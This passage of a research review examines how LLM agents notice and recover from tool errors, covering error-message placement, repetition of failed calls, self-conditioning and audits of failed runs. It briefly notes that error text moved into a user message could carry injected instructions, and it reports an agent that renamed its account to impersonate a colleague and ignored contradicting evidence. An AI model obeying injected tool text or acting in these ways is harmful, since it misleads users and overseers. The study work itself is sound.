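With the error left in the tool message, five of the original six models repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors, and they always stopped after an unrecoverable one. Llama-3.1-8B almost always called again after either error, so most of its high score on transient errors probably reflects a habit of calling again. The other models' perfect scores on unrecoverable errors may likewise partly reflect a habit of giving up.

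The study measures the choice of response, which is closer to recovery than to noticing, so the low scores in C0 don't mean that the models overlooked the error. A model that tells the user the service is down has clearly noticed the failure, even though this counts as the wrong action here.

Moving the error into a note without guidance made nearly every model retry. It also made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B call again after many unrecoverable errors, though they had always stopped before. Adding the guidance fixed this for both, but Llama-3.1-8B still never stopped. When Woo and colleagues let the C2 conversations continue, Llama-3.1-8B called the same tool until it ran out of turns in 55 of 60 unrecoverable cases.

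Stronger wording didn't help. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool again in all 60 cases, even when the text included "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed exchange stayed in the history and a new user message followed it. This result led to C3, which Woo and colleagues tested in a second study with new scenarios and 13 models ranging from 3B to 70B parameters.

With C3, both Llama models almost always stopped after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 100% of cases with C3, 95% with no intervention (C0) and 2% with C2, so C2 was far worse than not intervening. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases with C3 and in none with C2 or C4, so it needed both the failed exchange and the new user message to stop.

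For the other models, C3 was no better than C2. Averaged over all models, C3 led by 3.9 points in the smaller group and 5.3 in the larger group, but without those two Llama models the differences were −0.1 and −0.2. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3. The choice between the two forms seems to make a large difference only for the Llama family.

### Real coding sessions and complete tasks

Woo and colleagues also took 30 points from six recorded sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and inserted each of the three kinds of error at each point. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose a correct action in about 21% of cases with C0, 51.1% with C2 and 55.6% with C3. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were about 23%, 45.6% and 57.8%.

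The gain over C0 is large for both models, but the advantage of C3 over C2 is much less certain. It could easily be chance for the first model, and for the second it depends on the scoring, which accepted a response if any of its calls was correct. When Woo and colleagues rejected responses that mixed the correct call with others, the second model's advantage shrank from 12.2 points to 6.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The 30 data points also came from only 19 assistant messages, so they aren't independent.

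In the third study, the researchers built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine had to detect and classify errors by itself. On the loud faults in ToolMaze, the pass rate rose by 14.2 points for 7B to 8B models and by 10.5 points for 32B to 70B models. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient faults, where their pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. These gains came even though the engine's rules attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud errors and none to 66.3%.

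ToolMaze's scoring favours the behaviour requested in the guidance. A run with a transient fault can pass only if the model calls the failed tool at least twice. A run with a permanent fault passes if the model reaches the broken tool and then stops, whether or not it has done the task.

On Kraishan's 24 multi-request tasks, C3 made no measurable difference. Agreement with the correct final state changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Agreement was already between 77% and 80% without the notes, and one better decision may not change the outcome of a long task. The engine also treated missing tools as ambiguous and gave no guidance for them, although Kraishan had found that missing tools hurt recovery more than any other fault.

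The notes had a more striking effect on reports to the user. In a small test with six coding tasks, a data service refused access and the agent had no way to get the data. With the notes, two Qwen3 models reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without the notes, one model reported the problem in four of six runs and the other in three of six. They wrote a results file, which must have contained invented data, in two and three runs respectively.

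Putting tool output in a user message also has risks. If an error message contains malicious instructions, the model may treat them as the user's own. A note that recommends retrying can cause a second payment if the first one went through before the connection dropped. Woo and colleagues used only read-only tools in their controlled studies and recommend limiting this advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

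### Role, recency, history or information?

Unlike C0, C3 repeats the error in a user message, makes that message the most recent one and adds guidance. C2 also deletes the failed exchange, so none of the gains over C0 can be attributed to the message's role alone.

Recency in tokens probably explains little of the difference. At the decision step in C0, the failed result has just arrived, so the error is already at or very near the end of the context. C3 moves it closer by at most a few dozen tokens. The message structure changes more, because the last message in C3 is from a user.

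Comparing C1 and C3 comes closest to isolating the effect of the message's role, since both contain the same guidance. C3 did better on transient and fixable errors in 10 of the 13 models, but it also repeats the call and the error text, which C1 doesn't. C3 and C4 contain the same note in a new user message and differ only in whether the failed exchange remains. On average, leaving it out lowered scores by 3.8 points in the smaller group and 1.9 in the larger one.

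The guidance is a different kind of confound because it tells the model what to do, and the model may follow it without having worked out what the error means. Better information can also make up for a weaker form. When the harness had the exact type of each ToolMaze fault and added the guidance to the tool result, as in C1, agents scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than with the engine's C3 notes.

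In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) kept every error in the tool result and changed only its wording. They tested five recent OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents recovered from a rate limit, averaged over the five models.

| Text in the tool result | Recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
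| The cause | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and the name of the call to repeat | 88% |

One sentence made a difference of more than 80 points, with the message's role unchanged. The result also shows that giving up after a transient error isn't limited to small open models. The agents did better with "Operation failed." than with an accurate description of the rate limit, presumably because a rate limit is a reason to stop calling. Stopping is often sensible in practice, since a real service might reject the immediate retry that the simulated one accepted. The agents also had no way to wait.

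Extra guidance in an error message can make recovery less likely. When a login had expired, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of cases if the error gave only the cause, but in 6% if it also suggested running a terminal command, which the agent couldn't do. The agent had a login tool but usually left the repair to the user.

*Outcome Monitors* provides similar evidence for quiet faults. Its harness checks each tool result against expected patterns and adds a notice to it when something looks wrong. The notice raised the completion rate on difficult ToolMaze tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, the gain disappeared without the list of tools the agent could use to recover, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Delaying the notice made no detectable difference, but the test could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

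Woo's experiments are limited on the question of position, mainly because the engine rewrites only failures that arrived after the model's last turn. On the next request, the note is gone and the error is back in its original form. Conversations in the first study also had to fit into 4,096 tokens, whereas the warning about Priya's calendar in the workshop example was 36,000 tokens back when it mattered. None of the five forms has been tried on an error that far back.

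### A false claim in the agent's own reasoning

Some errors start with the agent, which may misread a tool result or make an arithmetic mistake and then build on its own false statement. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to reject such a statement if it appears to come from somewhere else.

They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning on a maths or logic problem, and kept only the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the reasoning. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared in a new message just before the audit instruction, which was either a user message, a response from a calculator tool or a system message with the claim inside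 a "memory" tag.

A second language model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the baseline percentage and the change in percentage points for some of the 12 combinations of model and subject, each tested on 30 problems. The user column shows results for a message containing only the claim. A version that began with "Wait," generally did no better.

| Model and subject | Baseline | User | Tool | Memory |
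|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the new messages significantly increased explicit correction, with the best message raising it by 23 to 93 points. User and memory messages usually helped most. The tool message was less reliable, and it made almost no difference for Llama on maths problems. This matters for agents because most error signals reach them through tool results.

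The memory message did not significantly improve the models' final answers. It raised the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false claim from 16.7% to 70.0%, but the share with a correct final answer rose only from 76.7% to 80.0%. Llama-3.3-70B also rejected the claim far more often, but its share of correct final answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that could be chance. The models had often worked out the correct value without mentioning the mistake. Much of the increase in rejections was therefore a change in whether they mentioned it.

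Reporting an error can be useful, for example if a person or another agent will rely on the intermediate result. But an experiment that scores noticing only by what the agent writes could show a large effect from the role of the message containing the error, even if that role has no effect on whether the agent recovers.

In another test, the source of the claim did affect the answer. On maths problems it had already solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from a user, tool or memory message. But telling the model to treat the memory as true without checking it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

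### Does any control separate role from recency?

The copied claim was in a different role from the original and closer to the end of the context. Repeating the claim just before asking for an audit might also have drawn attention to it, whatever its role.

Chen and colleagues ran one control for repetition and recency, using Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems. They added a second copy of the claim at the same late position but kept it inside the model's own reasoning. Explicit correction rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. When the second copy was in the memory message instead, the rate was 70.0%. Repetition and recency together therefore explain little of the effect in this case.

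The remaining 46.7 points, however, came mostly from a word in the tag that identified the kind of text, and little from the system role itself. When the researchers kept the system message but replaced "memory" in the tag with a nonsense word, the model corrected the claim in only 30.0% of cases, compared with 63.3% when they replaced it with "retrieved". The control covered only the memory message, so it doesn't establish whether the large gains from user messages in other models have the same explanation.

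The control doesn't show that recency is unimportant for old errors either. The original claim had only just entered a short context, so a later copy was barely more recent. When Chen and colleagues waited one more turn before adding the copy, the gains for Llama-3.3-70B stayed the same or grew slightly. This gives some mild support for having a harness repeat old errors, but one turn is a very short delay for an agent.

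Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied order and role separately. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions in user messages, tool results and saved memory notes, and tried them in both orders. For example, two lines might ask for field names in different styles, so a reply could follow only one.

Qwen 3 models followed the later line in 69% to 89% of these conflicts, Qwen 3.5 models in 60% to 81%, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models in 51% to 58%. Order mattered much more than source for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, which followed the later line 89% of the time but followed a user message over a tool result only 53% of the time. Source mattered more for gpt-oss-20b, where the figures were 58% and 77%.

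The experiment mostly used one-line instructions in short conversations, so the order effect isn't evidence about distances of thousands of tokens. The tool results also included a line stating their source, while the user messages didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of role from that of wording. Error messages also differ from these instructions because they report a fact and may not ask for anything. Still, the experiment shows that testing both orders is practical, and that results from one family of models may not carry over to another.

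Laddha and colleagues also found that the models usually followed one of two conflicting lines without telling the user about the conflict, which is discouraging for quiet faults. They searched these replies for phrases that pointed out the conflict or hedged about it, and found them in at most 2.9%. An agent with two contradictory tool results might also follow one without mentioning the other.

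Role and position may be hard to separate even inside the model. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to distinguish system text from user text could learn to do so by how close the text was to the start of the context, rather than by the markers between messages. In such a model, moving a message could change the role the model assigns to it, even if its marker stays the same.

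### Small and older models

Woo and colleagues tested open models of at most 70B parameters and always took the most probable next token, whereas deployed agents usually sample with some randomness. The commercial models in Chen's main experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Newer reasoning models may benefit less from having the false claim copied into a new message. In a small additional test, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the claim in all 57 trials, including those without the copy.

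Recent models still respond to who appears to be speaking. Edelman and colleagues found that models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 can mistake text in a tool result for a user's request if it imitates the format of a user message. Xu and Wu showed that the wording of an error strongly affects GPT-6 models. Neither experiment moved the same error message between roles, so the size of the role's effect in the strongest current agents is unknown.

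## What a failed call left in the history does to later actions

The exact text of a failed call usually stays in the agent's history, next to the error message it produced. The message gives the agent a reason to try something else, but language models also tend to continue the patterns in their context. The record of a failure can therefore make the same failure more likely, even when the error message is clear and recent.

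Suppose the agent scheduling the workshop calls create_event with the date "20 May", and the calendar tool returns an error requiring dates in the format 2027-05-20. The agent should resend the call with the date corrected. The two calls share nearly all their text, so an agent that starts writing the corrected call could end up repeating the failed one.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this pull by comparing how likely a model is to write the failed call before and after the failure enters its history. The *corrective gain* of a failure is

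G = log π(failed action | context before) − log π(failed action | context after),

where π is the probability that the model writes exactly that action. A positive G means that the record of the failure made repetition less likely, which is what a harness designer would hope for. A negative G means that the record made it more likely. The unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

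The record does two things at once. It puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", and split the change into two parts:

copying = log π(failed action | call and neutral reply) − log π(failed action | context before)

meaning = log π(failed action | call and error message) − log π(failed action | call and neutral reply)

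The copying part and the meaning part add up to −G. For example, suppose the probability of the failed call is 0.1% beforehand, 1.5% after the neutral reply and 2% after the error message. Then the copying part is ln(1.5/0.1) ≈ 2.7 nats, the meaning part is ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.3 nats, and G is about −3.0 nats. If the model had understood the error and acted on it, the meaning part would be large and negative.

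The main test used a simulated office with 12 tools, including ones for files, contacts and calendars. Each item was set at one point in a task, after some successful steps. Gumaan created each failed call by altering the correct one, for instance by dropping an argument or writing a date the way a person would. All six models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, were given the same altered calls, so the larger ones weren't tested on harder mistakes.

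G was negative for every model and averaged −17.4 nats. That is a factor of about 35 million for a whole call, which is possible only because the exact string was so unlikely to begin with. A more intuitive measure is the failed call's share of the combined probability of itself, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The table shows this share and how often the model would have repeated the failed call word for word under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token).

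| Model | Share before | Share after | Exact repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |

On average the share rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The share covers only those four calls, and a model can write many other things, so it isn't the chance that an agent repeats its mistake. The rate of exact repeats is closer to that chance, and it averaged 19%, with two models at zero.

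Copying accounted for 83% of the change. The error message slightly increased the models' tendency to repeat the failed call, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on faulty Python programs, the interpreter's error output made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but copying had a far stronger effect. The correct call also became more likely after a failure, by 4.3 nats, because it shares so much text with the failed one. The failed call gained much more, so the gap between them shifted 13.1 nats in favor of the failed call.

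### Moving the failed step

Gumaan also ran one of the few direct tests of position. In the standard record, the successful steps came first and the failed call came last. The altered record placed the failed call and its error before the successful steps, which moved the failure further back without changing the context length. Moving the failure back lowered the log-probability of repeating the failed call by 0.88 nats, averaged over two models (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.41).

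Gumaan puts this at about 3% of the effect and concludes that recency isn't the explanation. The figure is closer to 5% of the 17.4-nat average, but the conclusion holds for this test because most of the effect remained when the failed call was no longer the last item in the record.

However, the test provides little evidence about long distances. The tasks needed only two to four calls, and each call and its reply took up roughly 30 tokens, so the failure can't have moved back by much more than 100 tokens. The drop of 0.88 nats, though small next to 17.4, made the exact call less than half as likely after a very short move. It is unknown whether the pull keeps weakening over thousands of tokens.

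Changing the order also made the failure seem to have happened before the successes, so its step in the task changed along with its distance. The test measured repetition, so it doesn't show whether the models would have noticed an error less often when it was further back.

Copying may work even at a distance, because transformers contain attention heads that match the latest tokens to an earlier occurrence and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Once the agent has written the start of the create_event call, the best match in its history is the failed call, which continued with "20 May". This match depends on content, and a strong enough match can outweigh position.

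### More failures, better messages and a warning

A second failure of the same call raised the log-probability of another repeat by 3.3 nats over the standard record, and a third brought the increase only to 4.0. When the error message quoted the failed call, as many programming tools do, the log-probability of a repeat was 0.7 nats higher.

Rewriting the error message made no detectable difference, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Adding a system prompt instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the log-probability by 0.07 nats, well within the range expected by chance.

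Removing the text of the call made a far larger difference. Gumaan had the harness replace the failed call with a short description, such as a note that an attempt to create an event failed because an argument was badly formatted. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well in the two models Gumaan tested it on, so the improvement came from removing the call's text rather than from adding the description.

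This evidence complicates the idea of repeating an old error near the end of the context. The notes that Woo and colleagues tested in user messages named the failed call and its inputs, which is useful when the agent should retry. But if the call itself was wrong, quoting it may make it easier to copy. The evidence suggests that describing the failure without quoting the call would be safer, though Gumaan tested neither such notes nor the models that Woo and colleagues used.

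Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks for up to six steps each, using greedy decoding. The third column below gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action in the same run.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
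| The same, with a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both, but blocked the model from writing the same text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Less repetition didn't mean more success. The instruction was the only change that clearly raised the number of solved tasks, and its effect on repetition could be chance. The difference between 42% and 33% is only two of the 24 tasks. The model also had other problems. For example, 18% of its actions were prose when the harness required a call.

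Blocking exact repeats of a failed call doesn't necessarily make a model reconsider it. In one run, the agent converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to save the result, but it wrote the file's content in a form the tool couldn't accept. With the standard history, it made the same faulty call five times. When the harness blocked exact repeats, the agent kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

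### Why clearing the context can help or hurt

Gumaan found that deleting a failed attempt led to more repetition than any other option, although deletion seems like the obvious way to stop a model from copying the attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends clearing the context before every retry, based on a simple model of repeated attempts. Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about how the next attempt is chosen.

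In Yang's "context-contaminated restart model", an attempt consists of T tool calls, and it succeeds only if all of them do. If each call fails independently with probability ε, the attempt succeeds with probability

p = (1 − ε)^T.

After a failed attempt, the history contains the failure, and the error rate per call, ε, rises from ε₀ to ε₁. The effect compounds over the calls in an attempt. With ten calls and an error rate of 2%, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.98^10, or 0.82. If the error rate becomes 7.1 times higher, at 14.2%, the probability falls to 0.858^10, or 0.22.

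If failures stay in the context, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1), where p₀ is the probability of success on the first attempt and p₁ is the probability on each later one. With these numbers, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 89%. If the harness clears the context after each failure, every attempt has the original success probability of 0.82, and the chance rises to 99%.

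The factor of 7.1 comes from a single coding agent, Verdent, whose developer reported that it solved 76.1% of the problems in a software benchmark on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts in the context, assumes eight calls per attempt and solves for the error rate that would produce the shortfall. The model fits the data almost perfectly because Yang chose its one unknown value to match the one remaining number.

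Task difficulty could produce the same shortfall, because some problems are too hard for the agent to solve on any attempt. In Yang's own comparison, another coding agent, USEagent, started afresh each time. It solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, against the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Putting those figures into Yang's formula gives an apparent drop in success from 33% to about 7% after a failure, even though no failed attempt was left in the context. The factor of 7.1 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the harm from old failures.

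The recommendation to clear the context also relies on each retry being a new, independent draw, which isn't the case under greedy decoding. If the harness deletes the failed step, the model receives exactly the same context as before and writes the same call. This happened in Gumaan's test, where a third of the runs succeeded and the other two-thirds ended in loops. The 80% repeat rate is about as high as the measure can go in runs of six steps, because the first failure in a run can't count as a repeat.

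For example, a model might write a date in the wrong format with probability 60% and in the right one with probability 40%. If it samples its answers, three attempts from a cleared context all fail 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the failed call stays in the history and raises the probability of the wrong format to 80%, all three fail 38% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8), so clearing the context helps. With greedy decoding, however, the model picks the wrong format every time it starts from a cleared context, so retrying that way never works.

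Yang's model discards a whole attempt, whereas Gumaan deleted only the failed step and kept the successful ones. Neither result is a reason to avoid repeating the same call after a brief outage.

### Conversational inertia

Agents also imitate actions that didn't return an error. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, examined models' attention as they wrote new replies. Tokens in a new reply gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier replies. Attention to earlier replies grew as the history got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. They call the resulting tendency to repeat old behaviour *conversational inertia*.

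A maze experiment tested how earlier moves in the history affect an agent's behaviour. Every run started from the same place, with four moves already in the history. These either led sensibly towards the current position (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 steps to reach the goal.

One version of the agent saw only its last six rounds, so the four bad moves soon dropped out of its context, but it still scored only 3.1 after the bad start. Another version, whose history grew to 12 rounds before the harness cut it back to one, scored 32.8. The first agent probably copied the bad moves while they were visible and then copied its own copies, while the second lost the whole pattern each time its history was cut.

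An error can keep affecting an agent long after the original text has gone, because the agent imitates it and adds new examples near the end of the context. Measuring position only as the distance to the first error would miss these later examples.

Wan and colleagues sampled their models' actions with considerable randomness, partly to avoid the loops that greedy decoding causes. Under those conditions, periodically clearing the history helped. Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 with periodic clearing, 64.9 with a fixed window of six rounds and 54.4 with the full history. GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.1, 66.0 and 64.6 in the same three settings. The window and periodic clearing gave the agent about the same amount of history on average, so length alone doesn't explain the gap between their scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, that gap was only 0.6 points.

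The link between attention and behaviour is less certain. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it would choose with a shorter history. This reduced its attention to matching positions in old replies by 11% and raised its average score with periodic clearing to 72.5, but the same training raised Llama's score by only 0.6 points. They don't claim to have shown that this attention pattern causes the poor performance.

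A model can also keep repeating a reply after it has stopped being correct. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 48 maths problems one piece at a time and told them to ask for more information until they could answer. After the last piece, Mistral-7B solved 35% of the problems if its history contained only the user's messages, but 6% if it also contained its own replies. With its replies included, it tended to keep asking for more information even though it had already received everything. Including the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 90% to 69%. Şenol notes that keeping the replies also makes the context longer and moves the user's messages further back, so the content of the replies may not be the only cause.

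### Self-conditioning, separated from length

A low success rate on a long task doesn't by itself show that old errors cause new ones. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a task with four repairs, each of which an agent completes 80% of the time. Even if nothing in the history makes the later repairs harder, the agent will complete all four only 41% of the time. To show that old errors cause new ones, an experiment has to change the errors in the history while keeping the history the same length.

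Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user gave one word, and the model added its number to a running total. The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly, but keeping the total over many turns was harder. Even Qwen3-32B made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

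The researchers then wrote the model's earlier answers for it, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from length. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rose had to come from the errors, because the history was just as long. Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. They call this effect of errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will predict more errors after a history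 that contains many.

This is the cleanest evidence that old errors can cause new ones, but it doesn't show how their position matters, because the experiment varied how many earlier answers were wrong, not where they appeared. The effect may also depend on how hard each step is. Serval notes that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a simple count where they failed to keep Sinha's running total, since the count only went up by one each time.

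Real agents show similar patterns, though the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These are rough estimates, because one bad plan can produce a string of similar failures even if the agent isn't imitating its earlier mistakes.

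### Why thinking models escaped, and when they don't

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the text in front of them. The harness also removed their old reasoning from the history, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. It didn't need to, because the user's messages still contained all the words and a model could work out the total from scratch.

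Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't give the same protection, and neither did telling models to check their previous total on every turn. The checks filled up the context and sometimes introduced new mistakes.

Models escape the influence of an earlier error less completely when the history contains a full solution instead of a bare number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with failed attempts at them, and told the models to verify each attempt before writing a new solution. The table shows accuracy averaged over four sets of competition maths problems.

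| Model | No attempt shown | One failed attempt shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Failed attempts also made the context longer, but length can't fully explain their effect, because adding correct attempts generally improved performance. On a number puzzle whose solutions are easy to compare, the models' new solutions also resembled the failed ones more closely than solutions they produced independently did.

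As with Gumaan's instruction, accuracy still fell on most of the tests when the prompt included a warning that the attempt was wrong and shouldn't be copied. Some models that had correctly rejected the attempt recovered, but gpt-oss-20b stayed far below its usual accuracy, so a model can notice an error and still do worse for having read it. Cheng and colleagues also changed the order of the problem and the failed attempt, which raised accuracy somewhat but didn't fully restore it.

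Qwen3 reasoning models avoided the effect of earlier errors in Sinha's experiment but not in Cheng's. The most likely reason is that they could ignore the list of old totals in Sinha's experiment, whereas Cheng's prompt told them to study the failed attempt. Agents face both situations. A coding agent debugging its own failed program, for example, has to read the failed attempt, as the models in Cheng's experiment did.

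### What may not hold for frontier models

Gumaan's figures are the least likely to carry over. Within each model family, the larger model had a weaker pull towards repetition because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. A line fitted to the six models suggests the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan rightly declines to treat it as a prediction.

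Other experiments contradict a simple extrapolation. Rewording the error made no difference to Gumaan's models, but it changed recovery by more than 80 points in the recent OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested. Most of the models that Woo and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, giving up when they should have tried again.

Cheng's results agree with this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points after a failed attempt, and stronger models have since replaced them. Wan tested small or old models, and the large models Sinha tested answered without reasoning first. The safest guess is that old failures harm the best current reasoning models much less than these papers report, at least on short problems.

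Exact repetition isn't limited to small models, though. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents made the same call with identical inputs while answering questions from databases and documents. When planning one step at a time, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 29% to 45% of tasks on three of the five datasets. The figure rose to 67% when a weaker search tool returned empty results more often. GPT-5-mini repeated a call in 39.5% of tasks on one dataset but in about 3% or fewer on the others. The older GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever did, so newer models don't always repeat calls less often.

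These counts don't show that the failed call in the history caused the repeat. Gemini 3 Flash may have come up with the same search again because it still looked like the best one. The repeat rate on the document questions fell from 45.5% to 5.9% when the agent had to plan all the remaining steps after a failure instead of only the next one. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a full plan makes the model reconsider its overall approach. The agent that wrote full plans also planned only when a call failed, which gave it fewer opportunities to repeat itself.

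## Evidence of errors that agents and auditors miss in long histories

Several teams have examined records of real agent runs step by step to see how agents responded to their mistakes when nobody had told them to look for errors. Other tests give a finished record to a second model, the auditor, and ask it to find the step where the run went wrong. Agents leave much of the evidence of their errors unused, and auditors do worse on longer records. Both findings fit the idea that long contexts make errors harder to notice, but they also fit other explanations because nobody controlled where the errors occurred.

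### Evidence that agents left unused

In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged, and in 41 they had it in their input but never mentioned it. In the remaining run, apparently no agent received it.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run outside this sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two tool results showed what had gone wrong, but the agent did not react to either.

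Flagging a problem rarely helped. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged one in 29 of the 95 runs, and 34 runs included a response, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the false belief or bad data, and none removed all of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent returned to the same loop.

The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents use evidence. It excludes any run in which an agent read the contradiction, corrected itself and finished the task.

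### Long runs and short runs

Most of the 95 runs came from two systems. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed team, including a web surfer and a coder. CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a team of experts for each question.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 29 | 59 |
| Median length | 33 steps | 9 steps |
| Median gap between fault and visible failure | 18 steps | 5 steps |
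| Record contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| Someone or something flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Fault began as a fabrication | 7% | 39% |
| Harness supplied the final answer | 55% | 0% |

The 90% measures how often evidence was present, not how often agents neglected it, so it doesn't show that evidence got lost in the longer records. A longer run has more chances to produce a contradiction. Flagged problems were also more common in the long runs, because Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger that can detect loops. In more than half of the Magentic-One runs, the harness supplied a final answer that no agent had written, generally after the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, so those agents had no later chance to act on the evidence.

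In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already in the record when the agent made the mistake. These cases can be explained without supposing that later text buried an old error. The evidence might still have been far back, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure distance in tokens. They also left out seven records longer than 200,000 characters (roughly 50,000 tokens), where position might have mattered most. A single language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its labels for how agents used the evidence.

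Agents may also fail in different ways on longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures. Position in the context could explain the forgotten constraints, but it doesn't necessarily explain the planning errors.

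### Who responds to an error signal?

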